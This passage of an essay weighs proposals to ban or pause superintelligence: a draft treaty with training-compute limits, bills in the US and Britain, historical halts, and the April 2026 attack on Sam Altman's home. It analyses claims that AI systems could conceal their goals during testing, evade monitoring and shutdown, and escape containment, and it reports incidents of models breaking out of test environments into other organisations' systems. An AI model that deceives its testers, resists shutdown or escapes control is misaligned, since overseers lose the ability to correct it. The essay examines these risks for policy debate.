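Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone will die. Two months later, Scher and colleagues at the same institute published a draft international agreement. They present it as a practical version of the prohibition in the October statement, but it would stop much more than superintelligence and might last for decades.

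The United States and China would lead a coalition and run its executive council, and other states would join. The first of the draft's two main parts limits training by total computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

- The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- It would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.
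- Anyone could carry out smaller runs without permission.

Companies had already trained some models above these limits when the draft appeared. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the upper limit. People could keep using these models but could not train new ones at that scale, so this is a halt rather than a reversal in the terms of the first section.

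To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips provide, about $500,000 worth in 2025. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen running at half speed would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only about two weeks to pass 10²². The chip limit is therefore much better at preventing forbidden training runs than at stopping smaller ones from going ahead without approval.

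The second part restricts research. Programmers keep finding ways to train a better model with the same amount of computation, so a fixed limit on computation would allow more and more capable systems over time. Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and use interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods, to detect it. They call these restrictions narrowly targeted, but an algorithm that reduces the computation needed for training is useful for harmless models too. Joy had the same trouble when he tried to separate dangerous knowledge from the rest.

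Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed agreement, countries would forgo some benefits of AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments would gain powers that could be abused. They do not expect anyone to adopt the agreement soon, but offer it as an end goal and describe stages by which governments could reach it.

### The case for the treaty, premise by premise

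Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, used the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book as a test case. They were developing a method for checking whether decision-makers understand a safety argument well enough to act on it. In what they describe as a simplified interpretation, they reduce the book's case to four premises and add two that the treaty needs:

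1. Developers can reach superintelligence with current techniques, because abilities grow with computing power and data, and no barrier stands in the way.
2. Systems trained in this way will have goals that do not protect human survival.
3. A superintelligence with such goals would overpower the people overseeing it and escape containment.
4. The first fatal failure would be final, and people would get no usable warning because the system would conceal its goals until they had lost control.
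5. A treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe.
6. Countries must enact the treaty now.

If the first four premises are true, anyone who builds superintelligence with current techniques will cause a catastrophe. Barrett and colleagues note that Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the last two premises "far less fully".

The premise about goals rests on how developers make AI models. An automated process, rather than an engineer, determines a model's behaviour by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers until the model performs well in training. Nobody can yet read the model's goals from those numbers. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to play the video game CoinRun, with the coin always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program still ran to the far end. It had learned something that matched the researchers' goal only while the coin stayed in its original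 place. Barrett and colleagues accept such experiments as evidence but note that people dispute how far results from narrow programs apply to large language models.

Supporters of the premise add that almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and no risk of being switched off, so a system would tend to seek power whatever its ultimate goal. If people were in its way, it could kill them out of indifference, without hating them.

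The claim about concealment matters because it undermines testing, the obvious way to check the other claims. A system that could tell when people were testing it, and whose goals differed from theirs, would have a reason to behave well during the tests. A safe system would also behave well, so good test results would not distinguish between the two, and developers would need another way to inspect the system's goals.

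Barrett and colleagues examined several of the simplifications in this argument and judged most of them true enough to be useful. They were less sure of the first premise, because AI abilities have grown with computing power so far but might stop growing before developers reach superintelligence. They also pointed out that the argument leaves out safer training methods that researchers might develop. They suspected that nobody could completely dismiss every significant objection to the book's case.

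The case for a treaty can hold even if its premises are quite uncertain. If someone gives the first premise a 60 per cent chance of being true, and each of the next three a 60 per cent chance if the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13 per cent. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, because governments take strict precautions against disasters that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Jonas similarly said that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity.

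The 10 per cent figure is uncertain. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In it, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, so most gave a lower figure. The answers are also guesses about a technology nobody has seen, and specialists in training neural networks have no special knowledge of how governments would respond to a crisis.

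A 10 per cent risk also does not by itself support the premises about the treaty. Someone could accept the risk and still think a treaty would fail or another policy would reduce the danger more. Scher and colleagues answer that a country cannot solve the problem alone. They estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

### Where the other two camps disagree

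Supporters of pacing reject the premise that systems trained with anything like current techniques will have dangerous goals no matter what developers do. They expect safeguards to improve along with the models. They must also reject the claim that people would get no usable warning, because a threshold based on monitoring works only if a dangerous system shows signs people can recognise. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Pacing therefore requires monitoring methods to improve at least as fast as the models' ability to evade them.

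People who want a conditional prohibition can accept all of the first four premises, or they can think only that nobody has shown superintelligence to be safe. They disagree with the treaty's supporters about the last premise, at least if it means that governments must stop the largest training runs now. Miotti, for instance, would let companies keep developing other AI for defence and economic competitiveness.

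The treaty's supporters reply that nobody knows which training run will produce superintelligence. The opening article of Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed treaty, reproduced by Barrett and colleagues, therefore forbids any activity that materially advances towards it. This seems to me the real disagreement between the two sides, and it is partly technical. A government can leave everything short of superintelligence alone if developers can tell in advance how close a system is to it. Otherwise, somebody may break a narrow ban before anyone notices.

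### Is superintelligence near?

Some critics reject the first premise. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, let alone superintelligence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even very capable AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take a long time to adopt new methods.

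Scher and colleagues reply that in about five years AI went from being unable to hold a conversation to solving difficult exam questions. They also fear that AI systems will take over AI research and then improve their successors within months or a few years. They cite independent experts whose median forecasts for when that research will be automated range from 2028 to 2033. Such a feedback loop would partly answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because an AI company could use its own systems without waiting for the rest of society to adopt them. It would not answer LeCun's objection if current techniques have a limit that more research of the same kind cannot overcome.

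Butler's professor also projected a past trend into the distant future. The AI forecasts cover much shorter periods and use much better measurements, but they have the same weakness, because a trend may stop for reasons nobody has noticed yet.

Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim gives no date, so a late arrival of superintelligence would not refute it. But the timing affects the case for each remedy differently. If superintelligence is fifty years away, a law against building it would restrict almost nothing today, because nobody could break it. A treaty that stops all training above 10²⁴ FLOP would block a great deal of AI development in the meantime. People who doubt that superintelligence is near therefore have a good reason to oppose the treaty but less reason to oppose the October statement.

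The British minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that there was considerable uncertainty about superintelligence but that people must take the possibility seriously, in an answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Scher and colleagues would add that waiting for certainty will make AI chips harder for governments to track, as more people acquire them.

### Could people control it?

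Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a highly intelligent system would be uncontrollable. They distinguish a system's abilities from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. They recommend audits, monitoring, fail-safes and limits on what each system can access, like those engineers use for other dangerous machinery. On this view, the third premise is too hasty, because a system could be cleverer than its overseers without being able to overpower them.

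Campaigners point to events in the summer of 2026. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a controlled test environment and broken into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that some of its models had compromised three organisations. Anthropic and its evaluation partner had misunderstood each other about whether the models could reach the internet, so the models had not deliberately escaped.

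These incidents show that the precautions Narayanan and Kapoor recommend can fail, even at companies that know a lot about the danger. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its breach. But people did discover and stop it. The incidents are therefore evidence that control can lapse, but weak evidence about whether a much more capable system could end it permanently. They are also some evidence against the claim that people will get no usable warning, since they were warnings that several governments and companies responded to.

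A supporter of that claim could reply that capable systems, unlike clumsy ones, give no warnings. Research by the British government's AI Security Institute offers some support for this. According to Mondaq, the research suggests that as models become more capable, the ways they break a task's rules could become harder to detect and more damaging.

In September 2026, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told an audience that included several MPs that there was a serious chance of a Chernobyl-scale disaster, such as the coordinated sabotage of financial systems or power grids. According to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, he called such a disaster the best outcome if governments did not regulate AI, since the alternative was a permanent loss of control. He thought it unrealistic to expect everything to turn out well. His forecast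 supports strong regulation, but it is not enough to decide between pacing, licensing and banning AI.

AI could also do great harm without causing extinction. Barrett and colleagues observe that the book's argument overlooks catastrophes that people might cause with systems well short of superintelligence. A law that banned only superintelligence would not address these catastrophes, but a limit on all large training runs might help. Scher and colleagues argue that people who do not fear a loss of control could support their agreement for that reason.

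### The American bill

In September 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain turned parts of these proposals into bills. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) links both bills to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control. Neither country's government supports the bills.

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed safety legislation. In September he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. Sanders's case for the pause seems aimed at Amodei's idea of pacing. In a press release reprinted as Orlando Advocate's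 *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, he said that people racing towards a cliff "don't just ease up on the gas pedal" and should hit the brakes.

The pause would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the upper limit in the draft treaty. By Scher and colleagues' estimate, DeepSeek-R1 would fall below the American threshold. According to the Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune the systems covered, or release new ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. This condition is much clearer than a scientific consensus, but it depends on the department's staffing and rules rather than the safety of any system. A president who disliked the law could also prolong the pause by leaving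 posts in the department empty.

After the pause, companies would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. The permanent ban goes further than the October statement because only a later Congress could lift it, regardless of scientific agreement or public support. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to twenty years, and the government could dissolve a company that broke it.

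Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". He could hold this view without believing that disaster is likely.

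It is unclear exactly what the bill would ban. The press release describes superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. A shorter summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court might well decide that the second description fits a chatbot that already writes, translates and programs as well as most people.

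The bill also covers systems with traits that the sponsors regard as precursors of superintelligence. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* lists these traits as evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), objects that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. The sponsors did say that AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped control and broken into other companies' computers. They might reply that such systems ought to be illegal, and they want the new department to supervise the removal of these abilities. The bill would then reverse some existing technology, though its title barely indicates this.

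President Trump opposes such restrictions. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He had just asked officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, so he was probably talking about AI in general rather than machines that surpass people at everything.

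The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress and was still in committee in both chambers when Democrats won control of the House and the Senate on 3 November. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the House version, asked her party to put a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in January 2027. Even if both chambers passed it, Trump could veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each to override him.

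### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted, in the House of Commons on 8 September. The bill defines superintelligence by what it could do to the state, rather than by comparison with human intelligence. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, an earlier draft, covers any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police.

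This definition avoids arguments about what intelligence is, but an inspector could hardly test for it by letting a system try. ControlAI's draft therefore also restricts precursors:

- computing power, which the government would monitor through the companies that supply it;
- skills such as hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing weapons, which developers would have to take precautions against improving;
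- automated AI research, which the draft would prohibit outright.

If a company's work had materially improved one of the listed skills, a court would presume a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. The company could not defend itself against a charge of intentional development by showing good intentions. An individual could face life imprisonment, and a company a fine of £18 million or a tenth of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

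Miotti says a ban on superintelligence would leave other AI alone, but this is hard to reconcile with his organisation's draft. Making a model better at programming often makes it better at finding flaws in other people's programs, and the draft would require developers to identify and manage such side effects. The same uncertainty leads Scher and colleagues to propose banning large training runs and ControlAI to propose regulating much ordinary development. A legislator who wants to stop superintelligence before it exists probably cannot avoid such regulation, so the conditional prohibition may be closer to the treaty in practice than the October statement suggests.

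Sobel thinks Britain should raise the subject when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Both bills would commit their governments to seeking an international ban. A guest commentator for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that such a ban is in every state's interest because no state gains from a technology that nobody can control. This argument is persuasive only if governments agree that nobody could control it. A government that expected to be the first to control superintelligence would have a strong reason to reject a ban.

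More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November, but the bill was unlikely to get much further without the government's backing, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and their sponsors often use them to draw attention to a problem.

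## What the AI campaigns share with the older arguments

Campaigners who want to ban superintelligence fear much the same outcome as Butler's professor, but they would give up far fewer machines to avoid it. The table compares their position with those of the professor, Kaczynski and Joy. It leaves out pacing because the companies that propose it want to keep building AI.

| | Butler's professor | Kaczynski | Joy | Campaigners for an AI ban |
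|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feared outcome | Machines surpass and rule people | People lose their freedom to the industrial system | Something that copies itself, such as an engineered plague, causes a disaster nobody can contain | Superintelligence kills everyone or takes control for good |
| Reason to act early | People depend on machines more every year | Each new technology takes away freedom that reform cannot win back | Knowledge spreads, and nobody can recall a replicator | The first fatal failure would be the last, and AI chips get harder to track |
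| What would stop | All invention, and the use of machines less than 300 years old | All technology that needs large organisations | Research into certain dangerous kinds of knowledge | Work on superintelligence and, in stricter versions, all large training runs |
| What people would keep | Older and simpler machines | Tools that a village can maintain | Most technology, including some genetic engineering | Other technology and most existing AI |
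| Means | Persuasion, then law, after a civil war | Revolution by a committed minority | Agreements, inspections and an oath for scientists | National laws and a treaty |

The speed of change is a premise of both the older arguments and the AI campaigns. Butler's professor relied on it to show that machines would become dangerous, because those of his day were harmless. The AI campaigners also use it to argue that people would have little time to correct a mistake, since an AI that improved its successors might go from manageable to uncontrollable within months.

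The campaigners worry less about growing dependence than Kaczynski, Joy and the professor did. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence could overpower people who had never relied on it. Altman and Brockman are closer to the older worry, because they fear losing control even of a system that behaves as intended.

In each argument, the time to act is also limited. The professor thinks the chance shrinks gradually, so each year of delay makes the rebellion a little more painful. Yudkowsky and Soares think it will disappear when somebody builds the wrong system. Nobody knows when that will be, so waiting another year might do no harm or might leave it too late to prevent disaster.

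Deadlines of this kind are hard to test, because at almost any date somebody can say there is still just enough time. Anyone who had followed Butler's advice in 1863 would have gone without electric light and antibiotics to escape a danger at least 160 years away. This history is a reason to distrust the argument when it rests only on a trend. It is a weaker reason to distrust campaigners who can point to what existing AI systems have done in tests, although those results don't establish the date either.

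### What the campaigners leave behind

Kaczynski thought people could not keep the good parts of modern technology without the bad ones. The AI campaigners have to assume he was wrong, because hardly anyone would sign a petition against superintelligence if giving up the largest training runs also meant losing hospitals.

Many campaigners also reject the professor's most important premise, that people should never let machines surpass them. Someone could sign the October 2025 statement and still look forward to machines surpassing people, as long as it happened safely.

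The professor could have signed the statement too. It requires strong public support, which people can withhold for any reason, including horror at the thought of being inferior. A public that felt as he did could withhold it forever. The statement therefore unites people who want superintelligence later with people who never want it. The Sanders and Casar bill, with its permanent ban, is closer to the professor's position.

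### "Luddite" as a charge and a badge

Joy took care to say he was not a Luddite, but the technology journalist Brian Merchant uses the word as praise. His book *Blood in the Machine* (2023) is a sympathetic history of the English machine-breakers, and he applies that history to AI in the podcast episode *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026). Merchant has interviewed hundreds of workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. He sees a centuries-old power struggle in which employers use new machines as leverage to deskill workers and make their jobs less secure.

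According to a review in Salmagundi, the Luddites Merchant describes opposed exploitation, not technology or change as such. A writer in The Spectator accepts this but adds that they lost. Both descriptions are slightly too simple, because the Yorkshire croppers wanted the shearing frame gone, whoever owned it, and the framework knitters won some wage concessions before the movement ended.

Merchant's argument overlaps only partly with the case against superintelligence. He objects to how employers use machines that work as intended, while Yudkowsky worries about a superintelligence that doesn't obey its owners. If a company built one that obeyed perfectly, it would solve Yudkowsky's problem, but the owners would have more leverage over their workers than any mill owner had. Someone who agrees with Merchant might want a union contract or a law on automation, neither of which would prevent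 anyone from training a larger model.

Some ecological writers, such as Kirkpatrick Sale and Paul Kingsnorth, accept much more of the older arguments than the AI campaigns do. Kingsnorth's reasons for opposing AI are moral and spiritual, like those of Zhuangzi's gardener, so he would still oppose it even if developers proved they could control it.

Campaigners for a pause do not want to be grouped with other opponents of technology. PauseAI, an international group founded in the Netherlands in May 2023, asks for a "temporary pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems", according to Futurism. Holly Elmore, who leads a separate organisation called Pause AI US, complains in Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) that critics paint very different people "with one brush". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, agrees that groups which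 want regulation or a pause are distinct from those that want to destroy technology by force. He also thinks people were wrong to ignore the concerns of the Luddites, who then turned to violence.

Comparisons with the Luddites became more common in the spring of 2026, after several attacks. In *A violent reaction to AI is bubbling*, Rinehart (2026) denies that this is the Luddites' era but describes a "dark form of anti-technology politics". He cites an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre and told reporters that somebody had fired thirteen shots at his home and left a note reading "No data centers". An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the comparison but acknowledges that it is inexact, and warns against treating critics of technology as extremists.

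One difference is that Hobsbawm could call the knitters' attacks bargaining because the knitters had named terms that a single employer could meet. A single AI company cannot meet the terms of people who want all AI companies to stop, so attacking its staff would not be bargaining in this sense.

### The "Butlerian Jihad" and the attack of April 2026

In April 2026, news reports on a criminal case mentioned the Butlerian Jihad, Frank Herbert's fictional revolt against thinking machines. Early on 10 April, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outer gate on fire. Less than an hour later, according to the authorities, a 20-year-old Texan named Daniel Moreno-Gama went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Police arrested him there. Nobody was hurt.

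The Decoder reports that Moreno-Gama had called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" on the chat service Discord, and credits the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt with the discovery. The phrase suits an opponent of AI better than Butler's programme would, because Herbert's survivors gave up only thinking machines. But it also implies a holy war, and the campaigns for a pause or a ban ask for legislation and treaties.

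The username alone is weak evidence of intent. People take names from novels for fun, and Butler published his own call for war against the machines under the name "Cellarius". The authorities rely on a document they say Moreno-Gama was carrying. San Francisco police told reporters that it called for killing AI executives and their investors (Gold, 2026, *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home held without bail*). The Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home* quotes the document's author as saying he must "lead by example and show that I am fully sincere in my message".

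California charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard, and with attempted arson. He pleaded not guilty on 5 May. According to *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (Associated Press, 2026), the state charges carry between 19 years and life in prison, and he also faces federal charges over the device and property damage. His public defender, Diamond Ward, blamed a mental health crisis and said he had publicly supported peaceful measures against the dangers of AI. In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that detectives were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout.

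The case had not come to trial by 8 July, when Moreno-Gama returned to court. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the judge heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, meaning treatment instead of prosecution. Ward said the defence was not requesting diversion at the time and that Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis in April. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

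PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member. Stop AI is a smaller American group that wants to ban artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Its two founders had belonged to PauseAI until Elmore expelled them for wanting to break the law through civil disobedience.

Moreno-Gama had used both groups' public forums. PauseAI counted 34 messages from him over about two years and said that none explicitly called for violence. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." The Decoder reports that a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. Stop AI said that he introduced himself on its forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when he was firmly told that it would.

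These accounts come from organisations with a reputation to protect, but Stop AI had already expelled one of its founders in late 2025 after he allegedly assaulted another leader. When he disappeared, it warned OpenAI and the police that he might attack the company. OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place, but no attack followed.

Weiss-Blatt does not think disavowals are enough. She told Goldman that "apocalyptic AI rhetoric" can radicalise young and anxious people even when nobody calls for violence, citing Yudkowsky's warnings as an example. This is possible, and anyone who warns people that they are about to die bears some responsibility for how they react. But tens of thousands of people have signed the October statement, and one man's alleged crime, committed during what his lawyer calls a psychosis, cannot show how often such warnings lead to violence. Lubrano thinks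 it would be wrong to blame the groups merely for existing.

Campaigners who really expect extinction still have good reason to stay peaceful, quite apart from the wrongness of murder. Killing one executive would not stop his company from training models, let alone its rivals, and a treaty needs the consent of governments and voters, whom attacks are likely to alienate. It is therefore a mistake to doubt campaigners' sincerity because they only lobby politicians, though the line about being "fully sincere" seems to depend on that inference. Yudkowsky did write that countries should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, but he meant that governments should enforce an international agreement, which does not justify private violence.

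### The charge that AI warnings are self-serving

After the attack, Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* points out that Altman and other AI executives had spent a decade talking about AI in existential terms. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

Like Butler, whose readers wondered whether he was joking, the AI executives face doubts about their sincerity. Critics suspect them of having a commercial motive. A column in The New World argues that, especially early in the AI boom, companies had a good business reason to warn governments about what AI might do in the future, because the warnings implied that governments need not worry so much about regulating the harm it was already doing. A warning can also serve as an advertisement, since a product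 that might overpower humanity sounds impressive. A company that is ahead may also call for a slowdown to keep its lead.

The executives' behaviour gives these suspicions some support. They have kept building the technology they warn about. Altman and Brockman did not say who would enforce the limits they proposed, so OpenAI gives up little by proposing them. Common rules would also bind any rival that was catching up, and a large company can usually afford more auditors and paperwork than a small one.

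Altman's 2015 warning is hard to explain as marketing, because OpenAI was founded only in December of that year and had nothing to sell for years afterwards. OpenAI also says that its pause in September 2026 hurt its competitive position. That is the company's own account, but pausing training delays a company's work in a way that publishing an essay does not. Legislators now quote the warnings in support of bills that could send developers to prison, but this is only weak evidence that the warnings weren't meant to keep regulators away, since they could have been meant to and failed.

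The executives may well believe their warnings and also profit from them, much as Butler seems to have mixed jokes with sincere convictions.

As with Butler, the motive for making an argument does not affect whether it is sound. Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence long before the 2023 letter, and Stuart Russell, who gives similar warnings, works at a university. A reader can assess their premises without trusting anybody at OpenAI. The companies that call AI harmless also make money from it, so ignoring interested parties would exclude both sides.

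Self-interest matters more when an executive asks people to take something on trust. Butler's professor described steam engines and potatoes, which his readers could inspect. Only an AI company's staff, and the people they give access, can see how an unreleased model behaves in tests. If a company says that such a model is too dangerous to release, or that its safeguards are now good enough to continue, outsiders need some way to check. They also have reason to examine any limit the company proposes, because a threshold just above its own best model would keep rivals from overtaking it.

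## Whether a halt can be made to hold

Many people who think a halt would be wise still oppose it because they do not believe it would last. They argue that if somebody will build the technology anyway, those who stop lose the benefits and prevent nothing. Butler's Erewhonians kept their ban for four or five hundred years, but he placed them behind a mountain range where no rival could reach them.

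### Why a halt is supposed to fail

The most general form of the objection is the Technological Completion Conjecture, from Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds, roughly, that as long as scientific and technological work does not "effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could give them. On this view, if governments ban one line of research, instruments and general understanding will keep improving until the banned technology takes only a tiny effort to develop, or until somebody reaches the same capability by another route. Clancy, who reviews research on innovation, sees reason to expect this because inventors can survey what is possible far better than biological evolution can, so they may find the same useful things by many paths. He also sees reason for doubt because technologies with an early lead, often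 a lucky one, tend to keep it.

Bostrom accepts that the conjecture could be false. A capability might be too hard to reach however long people tried, or people might never develop a technology even though they could. The conjecture also sets no timescale, so a ban that held for three centuries would be consistent with it. It therefore counts against giving up a technology for ever, but hardly at all against a pause. It also doesn't imply that people will use every capability they obtain.

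The second objection is about incentives and does not depend on a theory of history. Anyone who carries on gets the whole prize if everyone else stops, and avoids losing to the others if they carry on too. Carrying on therefore looks better in both cases, even to someone who would prefer that everybody stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Butler's professor saw it happen to manufacturers.

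In arguments about AI, the rival is usually China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute's response to the October 2025 statement. The institute, a Washington think tank, pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. A columnist at TechCentral.ie argues more broadly that any country with looser rules than its neighbours would gain "a massive economic advantage".

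### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, told the best-known story of a successful reversal in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. At Nagashino in 1575, gunners helped destroy one of the country's most feared armies. But after the Tokugawa family took power in 1600, the shoguns licensed the gunsmiths and became almost their only customer. Orders dwindled, and the samurai went back to the sword. Perrin, who had nuclear weapons in mind, concluded that a people can give up an advanced weapon.

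The Tokugawa shoguns never banned guns outright, although *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists a "250-year Tokugawa Shogunate firearms ban". The historian David Howell showed in 2009 that villagers kept a great many guns, mostly to protect their crops from boar and deer. The lords also kept guns in their armouries. Japan did stop improving guns and using them on a large scale in war, but it had little need to do either because it had almost no wars after a rebellion in 1637–38. This was a halt, and peace explains it at least as well as any dislike of guns.

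A lord who wanted to overthrow the Tokugawa shoguns had the most to gain from breaking their limits on guns. To prevent this, the shoguns controlled the workshops, had guards search for guns on the roads to their capital, Edo, and made the lords' families live there, practically as hostages. The arrangement lasted more than two centuries, but broke down after American warships arrived in 1853. The lords bought Western rifles, and some used them to bring down the shogunate. Until then, a single government had been able to search the roads, and no foreign power had pressed it. The countries now competing over AI have no common government to enforce a halt, and they face pressure from foreign rivals.

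### The biologists' pause

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genes from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.

A laboratory that ignored the letter could have published first, and nobody inspected the laboratories. But few of them could do the work, their members knew one another, and all depended on the same journals and public funders. No one has shown that any of them broke the pause. It ended after about seven months, in February 1975, when scientists meeting at Asilomar in California replaced it with rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments.

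This is the clearest example of a pause that worked as intended, since it lasted only until people had written the safety rules. But there was not yet much money in the field. By 1977 several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin, and one at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the American health authorities had not yet certified as safe.

### A treaty without inspectors

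Joy took America's decision to give up biological weapons as his model of relinquishment. President Nixon announced it in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, extended it to every country that joined. The convention forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it does not provide for routine inspections.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty and then secretly violated it. From the early 1970s it built Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people. It stood to gain a weapon that its rivals had destroyed and could not use to retaliate. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments had suspicions but no proof. The scale of the programme became clear only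 after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violations in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the treaty, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a review by AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, gives the Soviet biological weapons programme as its best example of a government secretly doing what most people condemn. The treaty still achieved something, because no state now admits to having biological weapons, and the Soviet Union never used its hidden stock in a war. A treaty can be worth having even if one party cheats, as long as the cheating alone does not cause the disaster. The review points out that most past dangers grew with the amount of a technology in use, so that two power stations were about twice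 as worrying as one. If a single AI system could threaten everyone, a treaty kept as badly as this one would fail.

### Edited babies and mirror bacteria

At an international summit in 2015, scientists agreed that nobody should start a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly accepted it. Laboratory research could continue in the meantime. The October 2025 statement sets nearly the same conditions for superintelligence.

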